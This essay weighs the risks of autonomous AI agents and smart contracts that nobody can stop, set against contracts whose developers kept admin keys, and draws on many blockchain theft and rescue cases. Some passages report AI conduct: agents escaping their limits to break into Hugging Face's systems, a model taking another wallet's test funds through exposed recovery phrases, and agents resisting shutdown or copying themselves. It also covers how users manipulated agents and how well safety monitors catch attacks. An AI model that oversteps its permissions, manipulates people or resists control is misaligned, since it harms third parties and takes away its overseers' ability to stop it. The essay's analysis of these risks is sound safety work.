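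The safeguard also fails when an agent has wider powers. Each new action needs its own limits, and two actions together can allow something that neither allows alone. The number of pairs rises from six with four actions to 190 with 20. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) warns that letting agents sign transactions themselves, without strict rules on what they may sign, sharply increases their exposure to manipulation, false data and stolen keys. If an agent may call any contract on a blockchain, it effectively has no list of permitted actions.

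The maker must also decide whether anyone can add to the list later. If nobody can, the agent stays limited but can't adapt. If the maker can, users again have to trust the maker, and anyone who steals the key could add to the list too.

### Testing an agent that nobody can repair

Audits and machine-checked proofs cover only the contract around an agent. They don't cover the model, which is the program that matters most, and nobody can tell what it will do from the billions of numbers that make it up. In an announcement by the University of Bern (2026), Ari Juels calls crypto, meaning blockchains and the programs that run on them, a "hard" technology that enforces unambiguous results, and AI a "soft" one that nobody fully understands. The hardware can prove that a particular model ran, but this doesn't make the model's behavior any easier to predict.

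An agent's inputs are also harder to check before launch than a blockchain program's. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) points out that an agent may interpret ordinary language, respond to incomplete information and revise its plans, while a blockchain program follows fixed rules. Such a program can also receive inputs its developers never tried, but it accepts them only in a few set forms, and a proof can cover every possible input. No test can cover everything strangers might write to an agent.

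Spore.fun's agents ran into this problem within months, although nobody had changed their code or broken the sealed hardware. The agents stored the messages they received on X and used them when writing new posts. People repeated an insult until an agent began using it. A developer told Hu and colleagues that others kept posting about a token until the agent believed it owned the token.

Two of these agents, Adam and Eve, started with identical code. When a developer suggested letting the public help design their offspring, Adam rejected the idea and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute this to their different experiences. But language models' answers also vary by chance, so one disagreement is weak evidence for that explanation. Whatever the cause, testing one copy does not reliably predict what another will do.

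Even a good test record leaves a lot of room for mistakes. By the rule of three, 1,000 test decisions without a bad one rule out an error rate above about 0.3%. At that rate, an agent that decides once a day would make about one bad decision a year, and one that acts every 30 minutes, as tee_hee_he did, would make more than 50. Both figures assume that the tests resemble real use, and that assumption fails if someone is trying to mislead the agent.

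An agent that runs on a fixed public model is especially vulnerable to manipulation. An attacker can download the same model, practise on it in private and approach the real agent only after finding a message that works. The maker of an unstoppable agent can't respond by changing the model or blocking the message, as the maker of a hosted agent could. The limits on the agent's actions therefore have to hold even if attackers have already learned to fool the model.

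### Two incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows the value of being able to intervene when an agent misbehaves. A group of the company's agents escaped their limits and together broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes how OpenAI then overhauled its emergency procedures. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

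By OpenAI's own estimate, this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company could make this repair because it still ran the agents. The maker of an unstoppable agent could use the same monitor and get the same warning, but could not pause the agent.

The break-in also shows that control is not enough unless somebody notices the problem, since OpenAI had control the whole time. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten attempts to detect each one. According to Axios, the monitoring missed half the attacks in all ten attempts and caught only eight in all ten. A developer that cites its off switch as a reason to keep control should therefore also report how often it detects the behaviour that would make it use the switch.

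*OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet’s Sepolia Test Funds* (Jones, 2026) describes the other incident, in which a research model ran out of money on Sepolia, a test version of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum where the currency has no real value. The model used publicly exposed recovery phrases, which restore access to a wallet, to get at another wallet's funds.

The incident did little damage, but it shows that a spending limit works only if it covers everything the agent can reach. When its own wallet was empty, the model spent from somebody else's. If an agent did this with real money, nobody could simply reverse the payments. Costanza's design limits spending better because its contract controls the money and the model can only choose from the list.

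### Arguments over irrevocable power

Some builders think human managers are a greater danger than the agent. They say managers can steal, take bribes or leave, while an agent can keep following its policy. One builder told Hu and colleagues that with an agent, nobody has to wake at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction. Nous Research also claims, half-jokingly, that property truly belongs to whoever can defend it without help. On this view, an agent doesn't own its accounts if its maker can take them back.

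Hu and colleagues reply that removing people from the system only shifts trust to the model, which may be wrong, biased or easy to manipulate. Sealed hardware then protects the model's bad decisions as effectively as its good ones. Unlike the builders, Truth Terminal's creator, Andy Ayrey, considered adding human oversight. As the agent grew rich, he thought about putting its assets into a charitable trust with human trustees to guide its development.

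Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, study what would happen if agents could support themselves. They describe four levels of independence:

1. A person pays for the agent and can easily shut it down.
2. The agent earns enough to cover its costs, but still depends on a particular host.
3. It can move or copy itself, and new copies appear faster than others can remove them.
4. It can also change its own methods when circumstances change.

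Costanza doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It can't copy or change itself, but it is hard to shut down because a contract keeps paying people to run it. An agent can therefore be hard to stop without being especially capable.

Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no fully independent agents existed yet. They cited a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the test is a poor guide to what they could earn now. Qu and colleagues also point out that an agent needs to be profitable at only one narrow task. They add that an agent seeking steady income may find that crime pays better than honest work, even if its maker meant well.

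Qu and colleagues consider several reasons why agents that their makers can't stop might never matter. Developers may not want agents they can't control, but independence also protects an agent from bans by the companies whose services it uses. Laws may deter known companies, but not anonymous experimenters. They conclude that central control can make these agents rarer but can't rule them out. They may be right, but making these agents rarer is still worthwhile, and the chance that a stranger will launch a dangerous agent doesn't give a responsible developer a reason to launch one too.

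If an agent causes harm, they want courts to be able to freeze or seize its funds and hold liable anyone who launched it without required safeguards. They warn that treating the agent as a full legal person could let its maker escape blame. Some builders already expect to be held responsible. One told Hu and colleagues that his team remained legally responsible for whatever its agent did because the team could choose whether to keep it running. Giving up the ability to stop an agent may not remove that responsibility, since the Dutch court that convicted a Tornado Cash developer held his inability to intervene against him.

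Marino and Juels object to giving agents broad access to cryptocurrency. They imagine that an agent told to increase its holdings launches a pyramid scheme, which could keep attracting victims after someone shut down the agent. An agent could also offer automatic payment for a task, and the people who did the work might never know that an AI had hired them. Marino and Juels recommend spending limits, approval by a second signer, and tests of what an agent does with money. Many of these safeguards have to be in place before the agent gets access.

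They accept that some of their assumptions may be too pessimistic. Public transaction records can help investigators, and Ethereum's community has reversed transactions at least once. AI safety may also prove manageable. But these points give a maker little basis for planning, since it can't count on a blockchain's community to reverse transactions to undo one agent's mistake.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that Juels co-edited, adds a reason to worry about agents with innocent goals. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown usually help an agent achieve its goal, whatever it is, so a capable agent may gather money and resist interference even if nobody told it to. How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. A model that can only choose between donating, investing, changing a commission and doing nothing has few ways to behave like this.

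In its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave, Anthropic says it expects to give AIs more freedom to act as trust in them grows. It considers granting them high-stakes power that people could not take back a much bigger step, and prefers to avoid such decisions for now. Costanza would hardly count as high-stakes while it holds modest sums, but the same design might if it held a billion dollars or had a wider list of actions.

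The two sides disagree less if the power to stop an agent is separate from the power to use its money. Investors who fear theft only need the maker to give up access to the money. The maker could do so permanently and let a group of outsiders halt the agent, with a rule set in advance that sends any remaining money to a named charity. The group could abuse its power by ending the project early, but it couldn't profit from doing so unless it controlled the charity. For a maker who wants to show that nobody can steal the money or dictate the agent's choices, an agent that nobody can stop offers little more than this arrangement and carries much greater risk.

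## Losses after renunciation compared with losses under retained control

Unstoppable agents are too new to have much of a record, and nobody can monitor what people do with private copies of a model. Smart contracts have a longer history, anyone can see money leave one, and investigators can often work out who could have stopped it. The losses need to be categorized before they are totaled, because deliberately destroying a key is different from losing control by accident or forgetting that an old contract exists.

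### Aztec Connect

Aztec Labs gave up control of Aztec Connect on purpose, a year after it began closing the service. Aztec's *A giant leap toward a fully programmable encrypted zkRollup* (2023) said that the company lacked the resources to run the service while building its successor, and that regulators had not pressured it. Users had until March 31, 2024 to withdraw without fees. Aztec Labs would then stop running the sequencer, which processed everyone's transactions, and renounce its permissions.

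Aztec gave up its ability to intervene in April 2024. According to Blockaid's *$2.19M Drained on Aztec* (2026), it wanted users to be able to keep withdrawing their funds without the company's help. But withdrawing had become difficult because users had to run the withdrawal software themselves or find a volunteer who ran a sequencer, and millions of dollars remained in the system.

The attacker exploited a mismatch between two parts of the system. The zero-knowledge proof covered transactions in groups of 32, while the contract that held the money processed only the number declared as real in each batch. The attacker submitted batches that declared one transaction but contained two. The second was a deposit, which the proof system credited although the contract never checked that any money had arrived. After seven such batches, the attacker used seven more to withdraw real assets. All 14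 batches went through in a single transaction on June 14, 2026, which took about $2.19 million. The next morning somebody used the same flaw to take another $88,000.

By then anyone could submit a batch. This let volunteers help users leave, but it also gave the attacker access, and Rekt counts it as a contributing condition. Aztec Labs had upgraded the contract on April 10, 2024, just before it gave up the power to do so. MEXC reports that BlockSec found no sign of an outside audit of that change. It is unclear whether the upgrade introduced the flaw or the flaw was older. If the upgrade introduced it, the company made a mistake in its last change that it could no longer fix after giving up control.

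Keeping a key might not have saved the $2.19 million. Blockaid, which sells monitoring, detected the attacker's preparations six minutes before the theft. An automatic pause could have worked in that time, but a group of signers probably couldn't have acted that quickly. Someone would also have had to keep monitoring a service that the company had closed for lack of resources. A key would more likely have helped with the second theft, which began more than 15 hours after the first.

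On June 17 an older Aztec payment system, retired in 2022 and also without admin keys, lost about $2.2 million. According to Rekt's *Aztec Bridge*, the thief got in through the escape hatch, a function meant to let users withdraw if the sequencer stopped. The theft took three transactions over 37 minutes. A developer who leaves users an escape hatch should test it as thoroughly as the rest of the code, because nobody can disable it later.

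### Accident and neglect

Parity Technologies did not intend to give up its ability to intervene. It offered free multisig wallets for ether. Each wallet was a small contract that relied on one shared contract, called a library, for nearly all its functions. Parity deployed the library on July 20, 2017, the day after thieves stole over $30 million through a flaw in the previous version.

As the law firm Proskauer (2017) explains, Parity didn't run the library's set-up function, so anyone could still become its owner. A user of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, pointed this out in August, but Parity didn't act. In November a stranger with the username devops199 ran the function, became the owner and deleted the library.

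Every wallet that relied on the Parity library stopped working. Parity counted 587 affected wallets holding 513,774 ether, then worth over $150 million, in a report quoted by the security firm Sophos. Nobody stole the ether, and the owners still had their keys, but they can't spend it because the wallets had no function for switching to a replacement library.

Parity could have prevented the freeze by claiming ownership of the library or by removing the function that let an owner destroy it. Because Parity did neither, the freeze is poor evidence for keeping control or for renouncing it.

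Teams also move on to new products without deciding what to do with their old contracts. CryptoSlate's *The next DeFi drain could come from legacy contracts everyone forgot* lists eight retired contracts that attackers exploited from March 2025 onward, for about $10.8 million. The exchange 1inch accounted for almost half of the total. Another exchange, Raydium, lost $1.34 million from pools that no longer appeared on its website.

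Raydium and the lender Huma Finance covered their losses. Aztec Labs was also still in business, but Rekt found no compensation plan. Paying users back takes money, not an admin key, so a developer can promise compensation even after giving up every control.

In January 2026 a thief took $26 million from Truebit, a service for checking computations, by exploiting an arithmetic error that had been in its contract since launch almost five years earlier. Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026) adds that the contract had once held about five times as much ether as the thief took. It is unclear whether anyone still had the power to repair the contract, and its age alone is not enough to tell.

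Futureswap, a trading service whose team seemed to have left, lost about $1 million in two attacks within a month. In the first, the attacker briefly borrowed enough voting tokens to pass a malicious proposal. A control its developer has abandoned can be worse than no control, because attackers may still use it after defenders have stopped.

### Resolv and Drift

Resolv issues a token called USR that is meant to be worth a dollar. A customer pays in USDC, and a Resolv account then sets how many USR the contract creates. The Block's *Resolv's USR stablecoin depegs after attacker mints 80 million unbacked tokens* (2026) reports that a single account controlled this number, with no upper limit and no check against prices.

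On March 22, 2026, an attacker with the key to that account deposited 100,000 USDC and created 50 million USR. About two hours later they created 30 million more, according to CertiK's *Resolv Protocol Incident Analysis* (2026). They took about $25 million, and USR briefly fell to 2.5 cents.

Rekt's *Resolv Labs* traces the break-in to a contractor who had worked on another project that attackers had compromised. The attackers used a stolen GitHub login to get into Resolv's cloud systems, where the company kept the key.

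Resolv used the key to complete every sale, so it couldn't have destroyed it. But it could have written a rule into the contract to stop anyone from creating more USR than customers had paid for. Such a rule works without a key holder, and it would have made the stolen key nearly worthless.

Other powers Resolv had kept were useful after the theft. It paused most of the system and began repaying, at full value, people who had held USR before the theft. Most claims had already been processed, according to Index.vn (2026). A pause within two hours of the first batch would also have prevented the second.

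At Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, the attacker needed only signatures. A signed Solana transaction normally expires quickly, but a feature called a durable nonce keeps the signature valid indefinitely. According to BlockSec, the attacker used phishing or misleading requests to get two of the five members of Drift's security council to sign harmful transactions in advance.

On April 1, 2026, the attacker submitted these transactions one second apart and became Drift's administrator. According to c4lvin's *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), the attacker then listed a worthless token as collateral, switched off the withdrawal safeguards and took real assets against the token's invented value. The loss was about $285 million. Fortune (2026) reported that investigators suspected North Korea.

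Quiver Crypto (2026), an anonymous site, reports that six days earlier Drift had changed its council's rules so that any two of the five members could approve actions that took effect immediately. If each member has a 10% chance of being broken, as in Buterin's model, there is about an 8% chance that at least two are. Requiring a third signature would cut the risk to under 1%. A two-day timelock would have left time to notice the pending takeover and cancel the transfer.

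Drift could hardly have given up all its administrative powers, because an exchange of this kind needs to add markets and adjust its limits as prices change. But it could have given up the power to switch off withdrawal safeguards, or put a long delay on its use.

### What the KelpDAO attackers compromised

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token backed by ether. The attackers who stole $292 million on April 18, 2026 did not take over any of KelpDAO's own powers, although the theft resembles those carried out with stolen keys. OpenZeppelin (2026) found that KelpDAO's contracts had performed exactly as written.

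The attackers went through LayerZero Labs, the company that ran the one verifier whose approval KelpDAO's bridge required. LayerZero (2026) gives this sequence:

1. On March 6 an attacker tricked one of its developers and stole login credentials.
2. These led to the servers that told the verifier what had happened on other blockchains. The attacker altered them to give false answers to the verifier and correct ones to LayerZero's monitoring tools.
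3. The attacker flooded an outside data provider with traffic, so that the verifier relied on two altered servers.
4. The verifier approved a forged message, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH.

The two companies blame each other. According to Whale Alert's *LayerZero report* (2026), LayerZero says that KelpDAO had reduced the number of required verifiers from two to one. Oramas's *KelpDAO Blames LayerZero for $292M Exploit, Plans Chainlink-Powered Relaunch* (2026) reports KelpDAO's allegation that LayerZero staff approved the single verifier without warning of the danger. LayerZero has since refused to act as anyone's only verifier.

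The KelpDAO theft is strong evidence against depending on a single outside service, but it isn't evidence for or against keeping an admin key. If KelpDAO had made its settings permanent while the bridge required two verifiers, nobody could have reduced that number, but if it had done so after the reduction, nobody could have raised it again.

### Immutable contracts that survived

Uniswap launched its first exchange contracts in 2018 without an admin key, so its developers couldn't repair them later. The contracts mostly worked as intended, but in April 2020 an attacker took roughly $300,000 from one pool. The pool held a newer kind of token, which let the attacker start a second trade before the first had finished. Pools of ordinary tokens were not exposed to this attack. Auditors had described the weakness more than a year earlier. The developers built protection against it into the second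 version, which came out the next month.

Liquity lets people borrow a dollar-linked token against ether. Its developers launched the first version in April 2021 with no admin key and no way for token holders to vote on changes. When they launched the second version in January 2025, the first had run for almost four years without a theft.

The second version's core contracts were also immutable. In February 2025, soon after its launch, the developers found a flaw in its stability pools, where users deposit tokens to cover bad loans. They couldn't pause or repair the contracts, so they asked users to withdraw, and in May they launched a corrected version at new addresses. No theft was reported.

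Liquity's users had to notice the warning, pay to leave and wait about three months for the replacement. The system was only a few weeks old, so most of them were probably still following it. Aztec Connect's remaining users had already ignored or missed a year of reminders, so a warning would have reached few of them.

### Rescues by outsiders

The most famous rescue also did the most lasting damage, splitting the Ethereum network in two. In 2016, a thief exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts. The fund's rules stopped the thief from moving the ether for several weeks. Ethereum's community used the time to agree on a hard fork, a change to the rules of the blockchain itself. The fork moved about 12 million ether from The DAO and related contracts to a new contract, where investors could reclaim it. Proskauer notes that people who rejected the change kept the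 old blockchain running as Ethereum Classic.

Parity asked for similar help a year later and didn't get it. In December 2017 it proposed letting developers put new code at the address of a deleted contract. Hacking Distributed (2017) pointed out that the new code could differ from the old, so users could no longer check a contract with a delete function once and rely on it staying the same. Releasing the frozen ether this way would have weakened that assurance for everyone else.

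Parity was still seeking a rescue in 2019, when one of its leaders argued that a recent upgrade to Ethereum had strengthened the case for one, according to Fortune (2019). *EIP-XXXX*, another proposal to restore the library, stresses that most of the victims had nothing to do with the company. The community agreed to only one of the two proposed rescues, although both involved large sums on the same blockchain, so a developer can't count on a hard fork to reverse losses.

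Operators of a smaller blockchain can act faster. Berachain's main exchange used code copied from Balancer and had the same rounding flaw. Within hours of the November 2025 attack, the operators of the network's computers stopped the entire blockchain to protect about $12 million. They then installed an emergency fork that froze the stolen assets. crypto.news (2025) reports that Berachain recovered the full $12.8 million after negotiating with the person who held it.

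The halt stopped everyone's transactions, including those of people who had never used the exchange. Pinax's *Berachain Mainnet* (2025), a service notice from a blockchain data company, shows that its Berachain service was not back to normal until November 6, three days later. One of the network's leaders, known as Smokey The Bera, conceded that Berachain was less decentralised than Ethereum, according to The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* (2025). Users, and any government that might want the operators to intervene again, now know that they can stop the network and change its records.

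Arbitrum's security council made a more targeted rescue after the KelpDAO theft. The thief had left 30,766 ether, worth over $71 million, on the rollup Arbitrum One. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council replaced a contract with a version that could send a transaction in anyone's name. It used this version to move the ether to an address that only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can unlock, then restored the original contract, all in one step. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* dates the freeze to April 20, two days after the theft, but the council's notice dates it to April 21.

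The frozen ether was worth about a quarter of what the thief had taken, but the freeze also showed users of Arbitrum One that nine of the council's 12 members can move anyone's money. Several people on Arbitrum's forum praised the decision but asked for published rules on when the council may do this and who may request it. Law enforcement had provided information about the thief. A month later, Arbitrum's *26 May, 2026* (2026) listed a vote on releasing the ether under a court order to repay the holders of rsETH.

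A Stage 2 council couldn't have carried out this rescue, because Arbitrum One had correctly recorded the ether as belonging to the thief's account. A developer who limits a council to provable errors therefore gives up the chance to help victims of thefts that happen elsewhere.

The 2026 rescue of HongCoin depended on a control that nobody had given up. HongCoin was a planned investment fund whose token sale failed in October 2016. Investors should have got their ether back, but the refund function rejected anyone whose token balance was larger than a running total, which fell with each refund. As a result, some of the largest investors could not get their refunds.

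A researcher known as 0xFlorent found an old administrative function in HongCoin's contract that could add tokens to an account. The contract's arithmetic started again from zero after reaching its maximum, so adding a huge number could make a balance small enough for a refund. Only HongCoin's original multisig could call the function, and its signers still had their keys. They signed 41 transactions, one for each blocked investor. Another seven investors didn't need the fix. Together the 48 could claim about 1,004 ether, worth almost $2 million.

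The rescue cost little, but the investors had waited more than nine years. Throughout that time, whoever had the keys could also have interfered with their balances. If the signers had renounced their powers after the failed sale, as a responsible team might have done, the investors would probably not have recovered their money.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Control before the loss | Time to failure | Loss | Recovery | Would more control have helped? |
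|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity library, 2017 | Unclaimed by accident | 3½ months after deployment | 513,774 ether | None | Yes, with an owner or replaceable library |
| Aztec Connect, 2026 | Renounced | 26 months after renunciation | $2.28 million | None reported | Perhaps for the first theft, probably for the second |
| Older Aztec system, 2026 | No admin keys | About 4 years after retirement | $2.2 million | None reported | Possibly, after the first of three transactions |
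| Truebit, 2026 | Unclear | Almost 5 years after launch | $26 million | None reported | Only if someone had found the flaw first |
| Resolv, 2026 | One key could create tokens | Immediately after the key was used | $25 million | Most claims by earlier holders paid in full | No, but a faster pause would have |
| Drift, 2026 | Any two of five signers | 6 days after the rule change | $285 million | Unclear | No, the attacker used it |
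| KelpDAO, 2026 | Settings still changeable | 6 weeks after the break-in at LayerZero | $292 million | $71 million frozen | Only if used to require a second verifier |
| HongCoin, 2016 | Original signers kept their keys | After the failed sale | 1,004 ether stuck | Claimable since 2026 | Yes, the rescue needed it |

### Why the totals can't settle the question

Resolv and Drift lost about $310 million through powers that someone had kept over them. The two Aztec systems lost about $4.5 million after their developer could no longer intervene. The losses under retained control were almost 70 times as large, but this comparison doesn't account for how much money was at risk.

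Whether contracts with or without admin keys lost a larger share of their deposits depends on how much each group held. As a hypothetical example, if all the contracts with keys held $50 billion, losses of $310 million would be about 0.6% of that. If contracts without keys held $100 million, the Aztec losses would be 4.5%, over seven times the rate for contracts with keys. If they held $10 billion, the losses would be 0.045%, less than a tenth of the rate for contracts with keys. To calculate an actual rate, researchers would have to count all the renounced contracts, including those that never made the news, and nobody seems to have done so.

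The result also depends on how one classifies a few large cases. Adding KelpDAO to the losses under retained control nearly doubles them, to about $600 million. Counting the Parity accident as a loss after renunciation could reverse the ranking, if one values the frozen ether at a later price. At the price in early June 2026, the frozen wallets held about $1 billion, more than Resolv, Drift and KelpDAO lost together.

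Renounced contracts may fail less often than controlled ones but lose a larger share of their deposits when they do. According to Rekt, the two Aztec Connect thieves took everything the flaw let them reach. Resolv lost $25 million of the $141 million it held, or 18%. Two cases are far too few to establish a general pattern.

Loss statistics omit some of the most important events. They don't include the thefts a developer prevents by repairing a flaw before anyone exploits it, or by destroying a key that could have been stolen. News reports also don't mention when an immutable contract works, or an admin key stays safe, for another year.

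The Aztec systems are also unrepresentative, because Aztec Labs gave up control while it was abandoning them. Old code, little monitoring and users who had stopped paying attention could each have contributed to the thefts, so it would be wrong to blame the missing keys for the whole loss. Liquity's developers never had a key, but they were still working on the system and looking for flaws.

A fairer study would start on the day each developer gave up control of a contract. It would match that contract with one that had similar deposits, age and maintenance but whose developer kept a key, then record the losses of both for several years. It would have to include pairs in which neither contract lost money. Most of the data is on the blockchain, though researchers would have to judge from other records whether a team was still maintaining its system.

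Until someone does this, the most useful comparisons come from systems that have been in both situations, such as Balancer's two sets of pools and Aztec Connect. When someone reported a critical flaw in Aztec Connect's code in 2023, Aztec Labs paid a $450,000 bounty and used its admin keys to fix the flaw. It no longer had those keys when an attacker exploited another flaw in 2026. The bounty had also ended by then, which gave anyone who found the second flaw less reason to report it, so the missing keys explain only part of the difference.
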